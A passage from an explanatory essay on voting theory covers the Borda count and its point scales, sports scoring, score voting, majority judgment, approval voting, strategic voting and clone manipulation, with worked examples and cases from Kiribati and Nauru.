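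The gaps also depend on how many points unranked candidates get, as in the earlier example of a voter who lists three candidates out of five. In 2008 Slovenian officials gave unranked candidates one point instead of none, which reduces the favourite's lead over them by one point.

Under another remedy, the modified Borda count, a voter who lists k candidates gives k points to the first, k − 1 to the second, and so on down to 1. A ballot with one name therefore gives that candidate a single point. Fox and Bruyns object that this gives some voters more weight than others and pressures people to rank candidates they can't tell apart. They mention a 2021 mayoral election in East Hampton with as many as 66 names on the ballot.

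### Points that make people race

Sports organisers choose scales partly to influence how athletes compete. Voters for baseball's Most Valuable Player awards rank ten players, who receive 14, 9, 8, …, 1 points, so the gap between first and second is five times each of the others. In the Eurovision Song Contest, the top two gaps are two points each, the following gaps are one point, and every place from eleventh to last receives zero.

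A flatter scale rewards consistency, which sometimes annoys spectators. *How should we score athletes and candidates* (Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov, 2019) describes the 125cc motorcycle championship of 1999, in which Emilio Alzamora won no races but beat Melandri, who had won five, by 227 points to 226. Bernie Ecclestone, who ran Formula One, thought such results unacceptable and proposed a medal table for his sport. The driver with the most wins would be champion, with second places used only to break ties, third places only if the tie persisted, and so on.

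Kondratev and colleagues point out that under a medal table, a driver who wins more than half of the season's races is certain of the title, and may settle it long before the last race. A large gap at the top of the points scale makes each race more exciting but can make the season less so. They suggest that this conflict may explain why Formula One has revised its points so often. These considerations don't concern how good the drivers are, so a contest's scale is weak evidence about the distances between ranks.

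### Removing a winner or a loser

Removing one competitor from the results can change which of the others wins, in elections as well as in sport. In the women's pursuit races of the 2014/15 biathlon World Cup, Kaisa Mäkäräinen beat Darya Domracheva by 348 points to 347. Four years later, the authorities annulled the results of Ekaterina Glazyrina, who had finished tenth overall, for doping. This moved Domracheva from thirteenth to twelfth in one race and gave her an extra point. The two were now level, and Domracheva led on the tie-break because she had won more races.

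Every point scale violates Arrow's independence condition, so none can prevent every case like this. Kondratev and colleagues therefore propose two much weaker conditions. An athlete who comes last in every race should finish last overall, and removing that athlete should leave the order of the others unchanged. Likewise, an athlete who wins every race should finish first overall, and removing that athlete should not change the order of the others. Only one family of scales meets both conditions.

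1. Suppose there are four athletes, and call the gaps between places 1, p and q, starting from the bottom.
2. If one athlete is always last, the other three occupy the top three places, with gaps p and q between them. Removing the loser is sure to leave their order unchanged only if the scale for three athletes has gaps in the same proportion, p to q.
3. If one athlete always wins, the other three occupy the bottom three places. The scale for three athletes must then have gaps in the proportion 1 to p.
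4. Both can be true only if q is p × p.
5. With more athletes, the same argument gives gaps of 1, p, p², p³ and so on.

These are geometric scales. For four athletes, the points from last place to first are 0, 1, 3 and 7 if p is 2, and 0, 1, 1½ and 1¾ if p is ½. If p is 1, the points are Borda's. As p grows, the scale approaches Ecclestone's medal table. As p shrinks towards 0, it approaches the reverse, which ranks athletes by who has the fewest last places.

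Nauru's scale is not in the family, because its gaps shrink by a different proportion at each step. Suppose all the voters in the earlier profile of fourteen ballots rank a new candidate, W, above A, B and C. Under Nauru's Dowdall system, W wins and B comes second with 5.17 points to A's 5.08. If W withdraws, A and B tie at 8.83 each, even though no voter has changed how they rank A and B. Biathlon's scale has the same weakness.

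The two conditions don't determine p, so they don't favor equal gaps over other geometric scales. Kondratev and colleagues reach the Borda count by adding reversal symmetry, which requires that a sole winner not win alone again when every ballot is reversed. Plurality fails this on Borda's 21 ballots. A wins with eight first places, but 13 electors rank A last, so A also wins after the reversal.

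With three candidates, reversal symmetry requires second place to be worth ½. Either of the removal conditions then extends the equal gaps to four or more candidates, much as Borda extended his own argument. But someone who believes the top gap should be the largest can reply that reversing the ballots puts the largest gap between the two candidates each voter likes least, so counting the reversed ballots no longer reflects how voters are supposed to feel. Reversal symmetry is therefore persuasive only if the gaps at the top and bottom of a ballot should be treated the same way.

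A candidate whom more than half of the voters rank last can never come first if p is 1 or less, but sometimes can if p is greater than 1. The Borda count, where p is 1, is therefore the most top-heavy geometric scale that prevents such a candidate from winning.

### Steeper scales on American ballots

Fox and Bruyns also want a larger gap at the top, but their reason is to make it harder for a candidate with a majority of first places to lose. They test two new scales. One is geometric with p = 2, so the points double at each step. The other, which they call quadratic, makes each gap one point larger than the gap below it. The table compares both with the older scales for six candidates.

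| Scale | Points from first place to last | Share of first places that guarantees victory |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | more than 50% |
| Dowdall | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 | more than 62.5% |
| Doubling | 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | more than 66.0% |
| Quadratic | 16, 11, 7, 4, 2, 1 | more than 75% |
| Borda | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | more than 83.3% |

Only plurality always elects a candidate with a bare majority of first places. But the last column, like Borda's own calculation, describes the worst case, where all the other voters unite behind one rival. Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 American ranked-choice elections held between 2004 and 2023 under five versions of the Borda count, including the doubling and quadratic scales. Majority favourites lost rarely or never, depending on the version. This common objection to Borda's equal gaps has therefore mattered little in practice in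 American elections, though the voters were filling in ballots for a different rule.

### When a clock records the gaps

In sport, unlike in an election, one can measure the distances behind a ranking. Kondratev and colleagues took six men's 100-metre races from the 2015 Diamond League and averaged how far the runner in each place finished behind the world record. Scaled so that first place is worth 100 and eighth 0, the averages are 100, 73, 59, 49, 42, 27, 11 and 0. Equal gaps would give 100, 86, 71, 57, 43, 29, 14 and 0.

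The League uses Borda's points, and Kondratev and colleagues consider them almost the same as the measured scale. The two scales are close from fifth place down, but the measured gap between first and second is nearly twice as large as Borda's. Six races are also a small sample.

Even exact times don't determine the scale. An organiser who prizes exceptional runs may decide that a time one second faster is worth a hundred times as much. The same races then give 100, 51, 34, 26, 20, 11, 5 and 0. Choosing points therefore requires knowing both how large a gap is and how much it is worth. Asking voters for utilities instead of ranks is attractive because each number they report reflects both.

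### Nine voters and their utilities

Suppose nine voters have the following utilities for three candidates, on a scale from 0 to 10 that means the same to all of them.

| Voters | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 | ABC |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 | BCA |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 | CBA |

Here is how the candidates fare under the Borda count and under three methods that ask for more, or less, than a ranking.

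| Method | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 8 | 12 | 7 | B |
| Score voting (total) | 40 | 38 | 35 | A |
| Majority judgment (median) | 0 | 2 | 5 | C |
| Approval of favourites only | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Approval of anyone worth 5 or more | 4 | 3 | 5 | C |
| Approval of all but the worst | 4 | 9 | 5 | B |

B wins the Borda count and is also the Condorcet winner, beating A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2. Of the six voters who rank B second, four put B at 1 on the scale and two put B at 2, but the Borda count in effect places B halfway up the scale for all six.

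### Score voting

In score voting, also known as range voting, each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, and the highest total wins. If the nine voters report their utilities honestly, A wins with the highest total utility. Voters state the gaps between candidates themselves, so score voting does not need Borda's claim that the gaps within a ballot are equal. It still needs the other part of his argument, that the numbers on one ballot mean the same as those on another.

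This requirement is hard to meet. Suppose the four supporters of A reserve 10 for a perfect candidate and give A 9 instead. A's total falls to 36 and B wins with 38, although nobody's preferences have changed. One could require every voter to give their favourite 10 and their least favourite 0, but that would assume that everyone cares equally about the outcome, which may be false.

Score voting can avoid the influence of other candidates that Condorcet and Daunou objected to. If C withdraws and the voters leave their other scores alone, A still beats B by 40 to 38. But voters may well adjust their remaining scores to use the full scale, since otherwise they waste some of their influence. The four ABC voters would then lower B from 1 to 0, the two CBA voters would raise B from 2 to 10, and B would win with 50 points. So score voting satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives only if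 voters grade each candidate against a fixed standard instead of against the others on the ballot.

Score ballots let voters report the gaps that the Borda count treats as equal, but voters can also exaggerate. If one of the two CBA voters raises B from 2 to 5, B overtakes A by 41 to 40, and that voter gets their second choice instead of their last. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (2013), Green-Armytage compared eight voting rules in computer simulations and found the Borda count, score voting and approval voting among the most vulnerable to strategic voting.

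### Majority judgment

In majority judgment, which the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed in 2007, voters grade candidates in words instead of numbers. The candidate with the highest median grade wins. With nine voters, the median is the fifth grade when a candidate's grades are listed from best to worst.

Suppose 10 on the earlier scale means Excellent, 5 means Good, 2 means Fair, 1 means Poor and 0 means Reject. C has two grades of Excellent, three of Good and four of Reject, so C's median is Good. B's median is Fair and A's is Reject, so C wins.

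The method uses only the order of the grades, so it makes no difference whether Good is close to Excellent or barely above Fair. In score voting, the distances between grades can change the winner. If Good were worth 7 instead of 5, C would have 41 points and would beat A.

The median also limits the effect of one extreme grade. If one of the BCA voters raised C from Good to Excellent, C's median would still be Good, whereas in score voting C would gain five points and tie with A.

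But voters still have to agree on what the words mean. Suppose the three BCA voters mark strictly and call C Poor, although their opinion of C has not changed. C's median drops to Poor, and B wins with Fair. The same voters could also write Poor dishonestly to help their favourite, and their ballots would look the same.

Another drawback of ignoring distances is that C wins even though seven of the nine voters prefer B to C. The four ABC voters consider B slightly better than C, but both grades lie below the medians, so their preference has no effect. A defender of majority judgment would say that voters evaluate candidates one by one, and that Good is a better verdict than Fair. Someone who thinks an election should settle which of two candidates people prefer will find it hard to accept that B loses to C despite a 7 to 2 majority.

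### Approval voting

In approval voting, each voter marks as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Voters separate the acceptable candidates from the rest, without ranking them all or indicating the distances between them. With three candidates, a voter who approves of one casts a plurality ballot, and a voter who approves of two casts an antiplurality ballot. Each voter therefore decides whether their second choice gets 0 points or 1.

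The result depends heavily on how high voters set their threshold for approval. The same nine voters, with the same utilities, elect A if they approve only of their favourites, C if they approve of anyone worth at least 5, and B if they approve of everyone except their last choice.

Differences between voters can reduce this problem. Suppose 9,000 voters are divided into the same three groups, and each voter's cut-off is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. A voter who values C at 5 then approves of C half the time, and one who values B at 1 approves of B a tenth of the time. On average, A receives 4,000 approvals, B 3,800 and C 3,500, in the same proportions as the totals in score voting. Approval voting would then recover the distances without anyone reporting them. But cut-offs in a real election are unlikely to be random. A voter who expects a close race between A and B has good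 reason to set the cut-off between them, whatever utilities the voter assigns to the two.

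## Strategic voting and added candidates, from 1973 to 2026

Approval voting lets voters choose their own cut-off, so moving it to suit a close race isn't lying. Voters who must rank the candidates can misreport their preferences, however, as Daunou complained after watching the Institute's members vote. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no reasonable rule can remove the temptation to vote strategically.

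Their theorem covers every rule that picks exactly one winner for each possible profile without using chance, provided at least three different candidates can win. Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins, or manipulable, meaning that on some profile a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Manipulability by itself is therefore no objection to the Borda count. An assessment of the rule has to consider how much voters can gain from a false ranking, how often they can gain, and how easily they can find a ranking that works.

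The gaps between ranks affect which kinds of insincere voting can help a voter. Suppose first place is worth 1 point, second place s and last place 0, and a voter's true ranking is ABC. The voter can bury B by ranking it last, which adds s points to A's lead over B, or compromise by ranking B first, which adds 1 − s points to B's lead over C. Only compromising can therefore help under plurality (s = 0) and only burying under antiplurality (s = 1), while under the Borda count (s = 1/2) each tactic gains half a point.

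### From one buried rival to a winner nobody wants

Suppose 55 voters rank three candidates ABC and 45 rank them BAC. A leads B by 155 Borda points to 145. If the 45 vote BCA instead, A drops to 110 and B wins with 145. B would win even if only eleven of them switched. Any Condorcet rule would still elect A, because A beats both B and C by at least 55 to 45 however the other 45 vote.

A's supporters can retaliate by voting ACB. The scores are then 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B. A wins again, but C, whom all 100 voters consider the worst, finishes only ten points behind. If the two camps had 50 voters each, all three candidates would tie at 100.

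With four candidates, the worst one can win outright.

| Voters | Honest ballot | Ballot cast |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | ABCD | ADBC |
| 33 | BCAD | BDCA |
| 33 | CABD | CDAB |

On the honest ballots, A has 201 points, B has 200, C has 199 and D has none. On the ballots cast, D wins with 200 points, ahead of A with 135, B with 133 and C with 132. Yet each group has a good reason to move D up. If only B's supporters do it, B beats A by 200 points to 168, and if only C's supporters do it, C beats A by 199 to 168. A's supporters can protect A's one-point lead in the same way.

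This happens because the gaps between ranks are fixed. A four-candidate Borda ballot always distributes six points, so a voter can't take points from B and C without giving them to someone else. The candidate ranked second gets two-thirds as many points as the one ranked first, even if the voter despises that candidate. In score voting, the same voter could give B, C and D zero each. A steeper scale also helps. On Nauru's scale, the ballots cast would put D last, with 50 points to A's 53¼.

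Condorcet rules would still elect D on the false ballots, because D beats A by 66 to 34 and both B and C by 67 to 33. But the rules give voters different incentives to cast such ballots. On the honest ballots, A, B and C form a cycle, and minimax elects A, whose worst defeat is the narrowest. Under minimax, B's supporters would gain nothing if they alone moved D to second place. They could, however, vote CBAD, which would give C 66 first places and elect C, their second choice, instead of A, their third.

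### How many honest votes a lie is worth

Suppose a voter can either lie about their ranking or persuade some neighbours with the same ranking to come and vote honestly. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* defines a rule's manipulation leverage as the number of such neighbours needed, in the worst case, to guarantee a result at least as good as the best lie. Under the Borda count with m candidates, this leverage is m − 2, however many people vote.

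In an example with four voters, the ballots ABCD, BDCA, BACD and ABDC give B 10 points, A 8, and C and D 3 each. If the first voter lies and writes ACDB, A and B tie at 8, and A wins if the tie-break favours A. Adding one honest ABCD ballot instead would leave B ahead by 12 to 11, and adding two would tie A and B at 14, so the lie helps A as much as two extra honest votes.

A lie can never be worth more than m − 2, for the following reason.

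1. Suppose B wins if the voter is honest, and a lie elects A, whom the voter prefers to B.
2. The honest ballot already puts A at least one point ahead of B, and no ballot can put A more than m − 1 points ahead. The lie therefore gains A at most m − 2 points on B, so A was at most m − 2 points behind.
3. Each extra honest ballot gains A at least one point on B, and on every other candidate the voter ranks below A.
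4. After m − 2 extra ballots, A has caught up with all of them. The winner is now A or someone the voter likes even better, apart from complications over ties.

This argument also suggests why equal gaps do well. If the smallest gap on a scale from 0 to 1 is g, a candidate may need up to 1/g − 1 extra honest ballots to overtake a neighbour. That number, like Diss and Gori's threshold, is lowest when all the gaps are equal. Plurality is a partial exception because the extra ballots may elect the voter's favourite first. Either the Borda count or plurality always has the lowest leverage of any positional scoring rule, and in large electorates it is the Borda count.

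The table gives the leverage for 1,001 voters and five candidates. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places.

| Rule | Honest votes that a lie can be worth |
|---|---|
| Borda count | at most 3 |
| Plurality | 500 |
| Minimax | about 750 |
| Copeland's rule | at least 999 |
| Black's rule | 1,000 |
| Instant runoff | 1,000 |
| Antiplurality | no limit |

These numbers make the Condorcet rules look worse than they are, for a reason that is easiest to see with plurality. Suppose 500 people vote for B and 500 for C, the tie-break favours C, and the last voter prefers A, then B, then C. Voting for B elects B, while 499 extra votes for A would change nothing. The dishonest vote moves only one point, and most people would call it sensible. Leverage is high because honest votes for a hopeless favourite achieve so little. The Borda count scores well partly because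 every honest ballot also helps the voter's second choice against their third.

Still, the paper proves that no rule that treats voters equally and lets every candidate win on some profile can do better than the Borda count on this measure across electorates of every size. Any such rule either has unlimited leverage or has a leverage of at least m − 2 for some number of voters. The theorem also shows that limiting leverage conflicts with majority rule, because any rule that always elects a majority's first choice has a leverage of at least about half the electorate.

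### Groups of liars

A single voter rarely decides an election, so it also matters what a group can do. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) studies large elections in which a fraction θ of the voters share one ranking and everyone else ranks the candidates at random. Each rule has a threshold value of θ below which some group of voters can almost certainly get a winner they all prefer by lying together, and above which almost certainly no group can.

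The Borda count's threshold is (m − 2)/(m + 1), which is one-half for five candidates. Suppose 40 of 100 voters share the ranking ABCDE and the other 60 vote at random. About 30 of those 60 prefer B to A. If these 30 rank B first and A last, B gains 30 × 4 = 120 points on A. A leads B by one point on each of the 40 shared ballots and by an average of two on each of the remaining 30, for a total of 100, so B overtakes A. With 50 shared ballots, both totals would be 100, and with more than 50 the strategy would fail.

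Minimax protects A much better. The same 30 plotters can't make B beat A, so they have to make a third candidate beat A by a large margin. But the 40 voters with the shared ranking and about 20 of the others prefer A to both B and any given third candidate. The plotters can't change those votes, so A is safe. The plot works only if θ is below 1/7.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
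|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Black | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Borda | 25% | 50% | 73% |
| Antiplurality | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A lower threshold means a safer rule, so the Borda count is one of the worst rules on this measure, although it is the best on manipulation leverage. Both findings can hold because a lie under Borda often has an effect, though a limited one, and in a large group those small gains add up. With five candidates, each liar can count for as much as four honest voters. Under a Condorcet rule, most lies have no effect, but in a few profiles one lie can achieve what hundreds of honest votes can't.

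Few electorates resemble this model, but its ranking of the rules also holds for real data. Durand tested it on 11,215 profiles based on Netflix ratings and 10,044 based on 162 political elections. With three candidates, the Borda count was about as vulnerable to manipulation as Black's rule, and it became more vulnerable as candidates were added. Instant runoff was vulnerable in fewer than 12% of the Netflix profiles, whatever the number of candidates. These rates count every profile in which some group could succeed if it knew all the ballots, its members cooperated and nobody retaliated, so actual manipulation would be much rarer.

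### Is the right lie hard to find?

A lone voter can easily work out how to manipulate a Borda count, although computer scientists once hoped that the calculations needed to manipulate elections would be too difficult for voters. The voter gives first place to the candidate they want to elect and lists the others in reverse order of their current scores, so that the strongest rival comes last.

Two voters working together face a harder problem. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) give an example in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*. Two honest ballots, CABD and BCAD, leave A with 3 points, B with 4, C with 5 and D with none. Two more voters want to elect D, and ties go in their favour. Both put D first, for 6 points. Without overtaking D, A can take at most 3 more points, B 2 and C 1, and the two voters have exactly six left to give out. They succeed by voting DBAC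 and DACB, which brings every candidate to 6. If each had applied the lone voter's method in turn, both could have voted DABC, which would have given A 7 points, and they would have needed a third voter's help.

Fitting the points into such limits becomes difficult with many candidates. Davies and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two manipulators, and a separate proof appeared the same year. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) extends the analysis to elections with very few honest voters and describes the case of more than two manipulators as open.

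However, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and most cases are easy. Davies and colleagues also devised a quick method that gives the most points to the candidates who can best take them without overtaking the manipulators' preferred candidate. In 32,502 random elections with up to 128 candidates, it found the smallest possible group of manipulators 99% of the time, and it did equally well when voters tended to copy each other. The older method, which adds one manipulator at a time, never uses more than one above the minimum. With three or four candidates, as in the examples of burying, nobody needs a computer. Not knowing other people's ballots is a more serious obstacle than the arithmetic.

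### Voters in the laboratory

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested how much that information matters. They put 144 people, mostly students at Bonn, into committees of three that chose among four options by Borda points, from 4 for first place down to 1 for last. Each member was paid a different sum depending on which option won, so that the three members' rankings were ABCD, BACD and CBAD. If all three vote honestly, B wins with 10 points, followed by A with 9, C with 8 and D with 3. The first member can earn an extra €1.50 by voting ADCB instead, which lowers B to 8 points and elects A.

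In half of the sessions, this member knew the others' preferences but not their votes. Only 11% of these members cast a ballot that would have elected A in one version of the game, and 17% in another. In the other sessions, they saw the other two ballots before voting, and they took 50% and 52% of their opportunities to get a better result. Whether A or B paid everyone equally made no difference, so the members don't seem to have held back out of fairness.

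Caution explains more, because the lie is risky. After it, A leads B and C by only one point, so if the second member mistakenly swaps A and C, C wins and the liar gets their third choice. Many members avoided this risk. When they didn't know the others' votes, 47% put their second choice, B, first so that B would win comfortably. These ballots were also insincere. Only 31% of all the informed members' ballots were honest, compared with 75% of the ballots from members who knew only their own preferences.

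Kube and Puppe regard 50% as an upper limit for elections in general, since a committee of three whose last voter sees the other ballots is about as easy to manipulate as an election can be. That is plausible for isolated voters, but an hour-long laboratory session provides little evidence about supporters whom party organisers tell how to vote, or about people who, like members of the Institute, vote together for years and can learn from experience.

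Other experiments compared the Borda count with rival rules. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) found that plurality produced the most sincere votes and the most votes that were best responses to the situation, while the Borda count produced the fewest of both. Her subjects thus lied more under Borda, but less effectively. In 1996 Robert Forsythe and co-authors ran series of three-candidate elections under plurality, approval voting and the Borda count, with and without opinion polls. Voters behaved strategically, and by the end of a series most votes fitted a single equilibrium, in which no voter could gain by changing only their own ballot. Plurality elections usually came down to two serious candidates, while the Borda count and approval voting often produced close three-way races. Condorcet losers occasionally won under all three rules, including the Borda count,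 which never elects one when the ballots are honest.

Strategic voting may also do some good. In *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, a title that refers to the remark attributed to Borda, Lehtinen (2007) simulated elections with sincere voters and with voters who maximised their expected utility. Total utility was higher with the strategic voters, even when only some groups voted strategically or when their information was unreliable. This is probably because voters risk burying a rival only if they care enough about the difference, so their false ballots contain some information about strength of preference that equal gaps leave out. The benefit depends on voters judging the risks well, and in the four-candidate example everyone misjudged them and D won.

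### Adding candidates to change the gaps

People can also change the result of a Borda election before anyone votes, by choosing which candidates run. Suppose eleven voters are at positions 0, 1, 2, …, 10 on a left-to-right line, and each prefers candidates who are closer. Candidate A is at 5.25 and candidate B is at 6.25. The voters from 0 to 5 prefer A, so A wins by 6 to 5.

Now two more candidates enter on the right, C at 8.25 and D at 10.25. The table gives each candidate's votes in every pairwise contest and their Borda score, which is the sum of these votes.

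| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 |
| B | 5 | – | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| C | 4 | 3 | – | 10 | 17 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | 6 |

B now wins, although no voter has moved and A still beats every rival head to head. B gets one more vote than A against C and one more against D, which outweighs A's lead of one vote over B. If A's allies respond by nominating candidates at 2.25 and 0.25, A wins again by 36 points to 35. The result then depends on which side can nominate more candidates, whereas any Condorcet rule elects A throughout.

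The effect is even stronger with clones, candidates so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other. Suppose 90 voters prefer A to B and 10 prefer B to A. B's party adds nine clones whom everyone ranks just below B. Each of A's 90 supporters still puts A one point ahead of B, but each of B's 10 supporters now puts B ten points ahead of A, so B wins by 910 points to 900. In general, if a fraction b of the voters prefer B to A, B overtakes A once there are more than 1/b − 2 clones. A party with any supporters can therefore win if it can nominate enough candidates.

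However, the clones must be clearly inferior to B. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to two clones of B, the other 40 prefer both clones to A, and each group splits evenly over which clone is better. A has 120 points and each clone has 90. Adding more clones that split both groups evenly never lets one of them overtake a majority's favourite.

Dummett discussed this tactic in a 1998 article, *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*. His standard case was a new option that every voter ranks immediately below an existing one, which can make the existing option win. C is such an option in the earlier election with 13 ABC and eight BCA ballots. Dummett considered agenda manipulation a more serious defect of the Borda count than false voting, and proposed adjusting the scores to offset it. Adding a slightly worse version of one's own proposal usually does not require guessing how others will vote, as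 casting a false ballot does.

Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, asks whether the change of winner can ever be justified. If the new options are obviously copies of a popular project with a few pennies thrown away, they give no new information about the voters, and the result should stay the same. If nothing is known about the options except their labels, the original project's success against them may be slight evidence in its favour, but the Borda count lets this evidence outweigh any majority. Laplace's defence of equal gaps doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the options' merits are independent, and those of clones aren't.

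Clones affect other rules differently. Under plurality, they usually split their supporters' votes and hurt each other, the fault Borda wanted to correct. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule are immune to clones, but not every Condorcet rule is. If four voters rank ABC, five BCA and four CAB, Kemeny's rule elects B. If three clones replace B and all 13 voters rank the clones in the same order, Kemeny's rule elects A, because A's majority over B now counts three times.

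### Kiribati and Nauru

Politicians have used both tactics in the Pacific. From 1979 until 2002, members of parliament in Kiribati used a form of the Borda count to choose three or four candidates for president, and the public then elected one of them by plurality. Each member ranked four people, and anyone else received no points from that ballot. According to Reilly, tactical voting was an important part of the nominations from at least 1991.

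This arrangement gives members a reason to bury their favourite's rivals. Suppose a parliament has 39 members in three equal groups, whose favourites are P, Q and R, and can nominate three people for a public vote. Each member ranks four people, who get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If the groups vote PQRU, QRPV and RPQW, the three favourites get 117 points each and the outsiders U, V and W get 13 each. But each group wants its favourite to face weak opponents in the public vote. If the groups instead vote PUVW, QVWU and RWUV, the outsiders get 78 points each and are nominated ahead of the favourites, who get 52 each. Burying does more damage here than in an ordinary election because a rival who misses the shortlist never reaches the voters.

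Fraenkel and Grofman report the MP Roland Kun's account that factions in Nauru tried to lower their main competitors' totals by nominating "buffer candidates" whom they didn't expect to win. This tactic is less effective on Nauru's steeper scale than it would be with equal gaps, but factions still have an incentive to use it.

### Letting voters leave names out

One response to burying is to accept incomplete ballots, so that voters don't have to give points to candidates they dislike. Whether this helps depends on how officials score the blanks. In the election with 55 ABC and 45 BAC voters, A's supporters give A a 55-point lead over B. B's 45 supporters can overturn this if each of their ballots puts B more than 1.22 points ahead of A.

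| Scoring of unlisted candidates | BAC | B alone | BCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and first place keeps its full 2 points | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal shares of the remaining points | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
| Modified Borda count | 1 | 1 | 2 |

*B's lead over A on one ballot*

If first place keeps its full value, B's supporters can bury A by listing only B. This is safer than voting BCA because C gets no points. If A's supporters also list only their favorite, the election becomes a plurality vote, which A wins. This prevents an unwanted candidate from winning, but the ballots no longer show any second choices. Dividing the remaining points equally reduces the reward for leaving names out, but B still wins in this example.

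The modified Borda count removes the reward for naming only one candidate, because such a ballot puts B only one point ahead of A, the same as an honest ranking. The voter can still bury A by ranking C between B and A. The rule therefore discourages the safe form of burying but not this one, which is dangerous because it can elect a candidate nobody wants. It also doesn't stop a party from gaining by running clones, since the party can ask its supporters to list all of its candidates.

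### Giving less weight to weak candidates

Nehring's remedy for added candidates keeps Borda's comparisons but changes how much each one counts. In an ordinary Borda count, an extra vote against a candidate nobody ranks first is worth as much as an extra vote against the favourite. Under his Pluri-Borda rule, each comparison counts in proportion to the number of voters who rank the rival first. Candidate A's score can also be read as the probability that one randomly chosen voter prefers A to the first choice of another, counting as half the cases where A is that first choice. The candidate with the highest score wins.

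A clone whom everyone ranks just below B has no first places, so it has no weight. In the election with nine clones, only the contest between A and B counts, and A wins by 90 to 10. The rule also corrects the example with eleven voters. A has six first places there, B and C have two each, and D has one. Counting 5½ votes for each candidate's comparison with itself, the weighted totals are

- A: 6 × 5½ + 2 × 6 + 2 × 7 + 1 × 8 = 67
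- B: 6 × 5 + 2 × 5½ + 2 × 8 + 1 × 9 = 66

A wins narrowly. The rule no longer assigns fixed points to each place, because the gap between two ranks depends on how many people support the candidates around them.

It doesn't satisfy Condorcet's supporters, since it still elects B on the 81 ballots of 1785. It also isn't fully immune to clones. Suppose 51 voters rank ABC, 39 BCA and 10 CBA. B and C are clones, and B wins with a weighted total of 5,349 to A's 5,049. If C withdraws, A beats B by 51 to 49. A party can therefore still gain by running a second candidate who attracts some first places.

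The same ballots show another drawback. If the ten CBA voters come to prefer B to C and vote BCA, C loses all its first places and its weight. Only the contest between A and B then matters, and A wins by 51 to 49, so moving B up on ten ballots makes B lose. Nehring accepts this, arguing that the change in C's support is a good reason to change the weights. He also sets strategic voting aside, to ask only which candidate is best when the rankings are known. But the ten voters can elect B, now their first choice, by still ranking C first.
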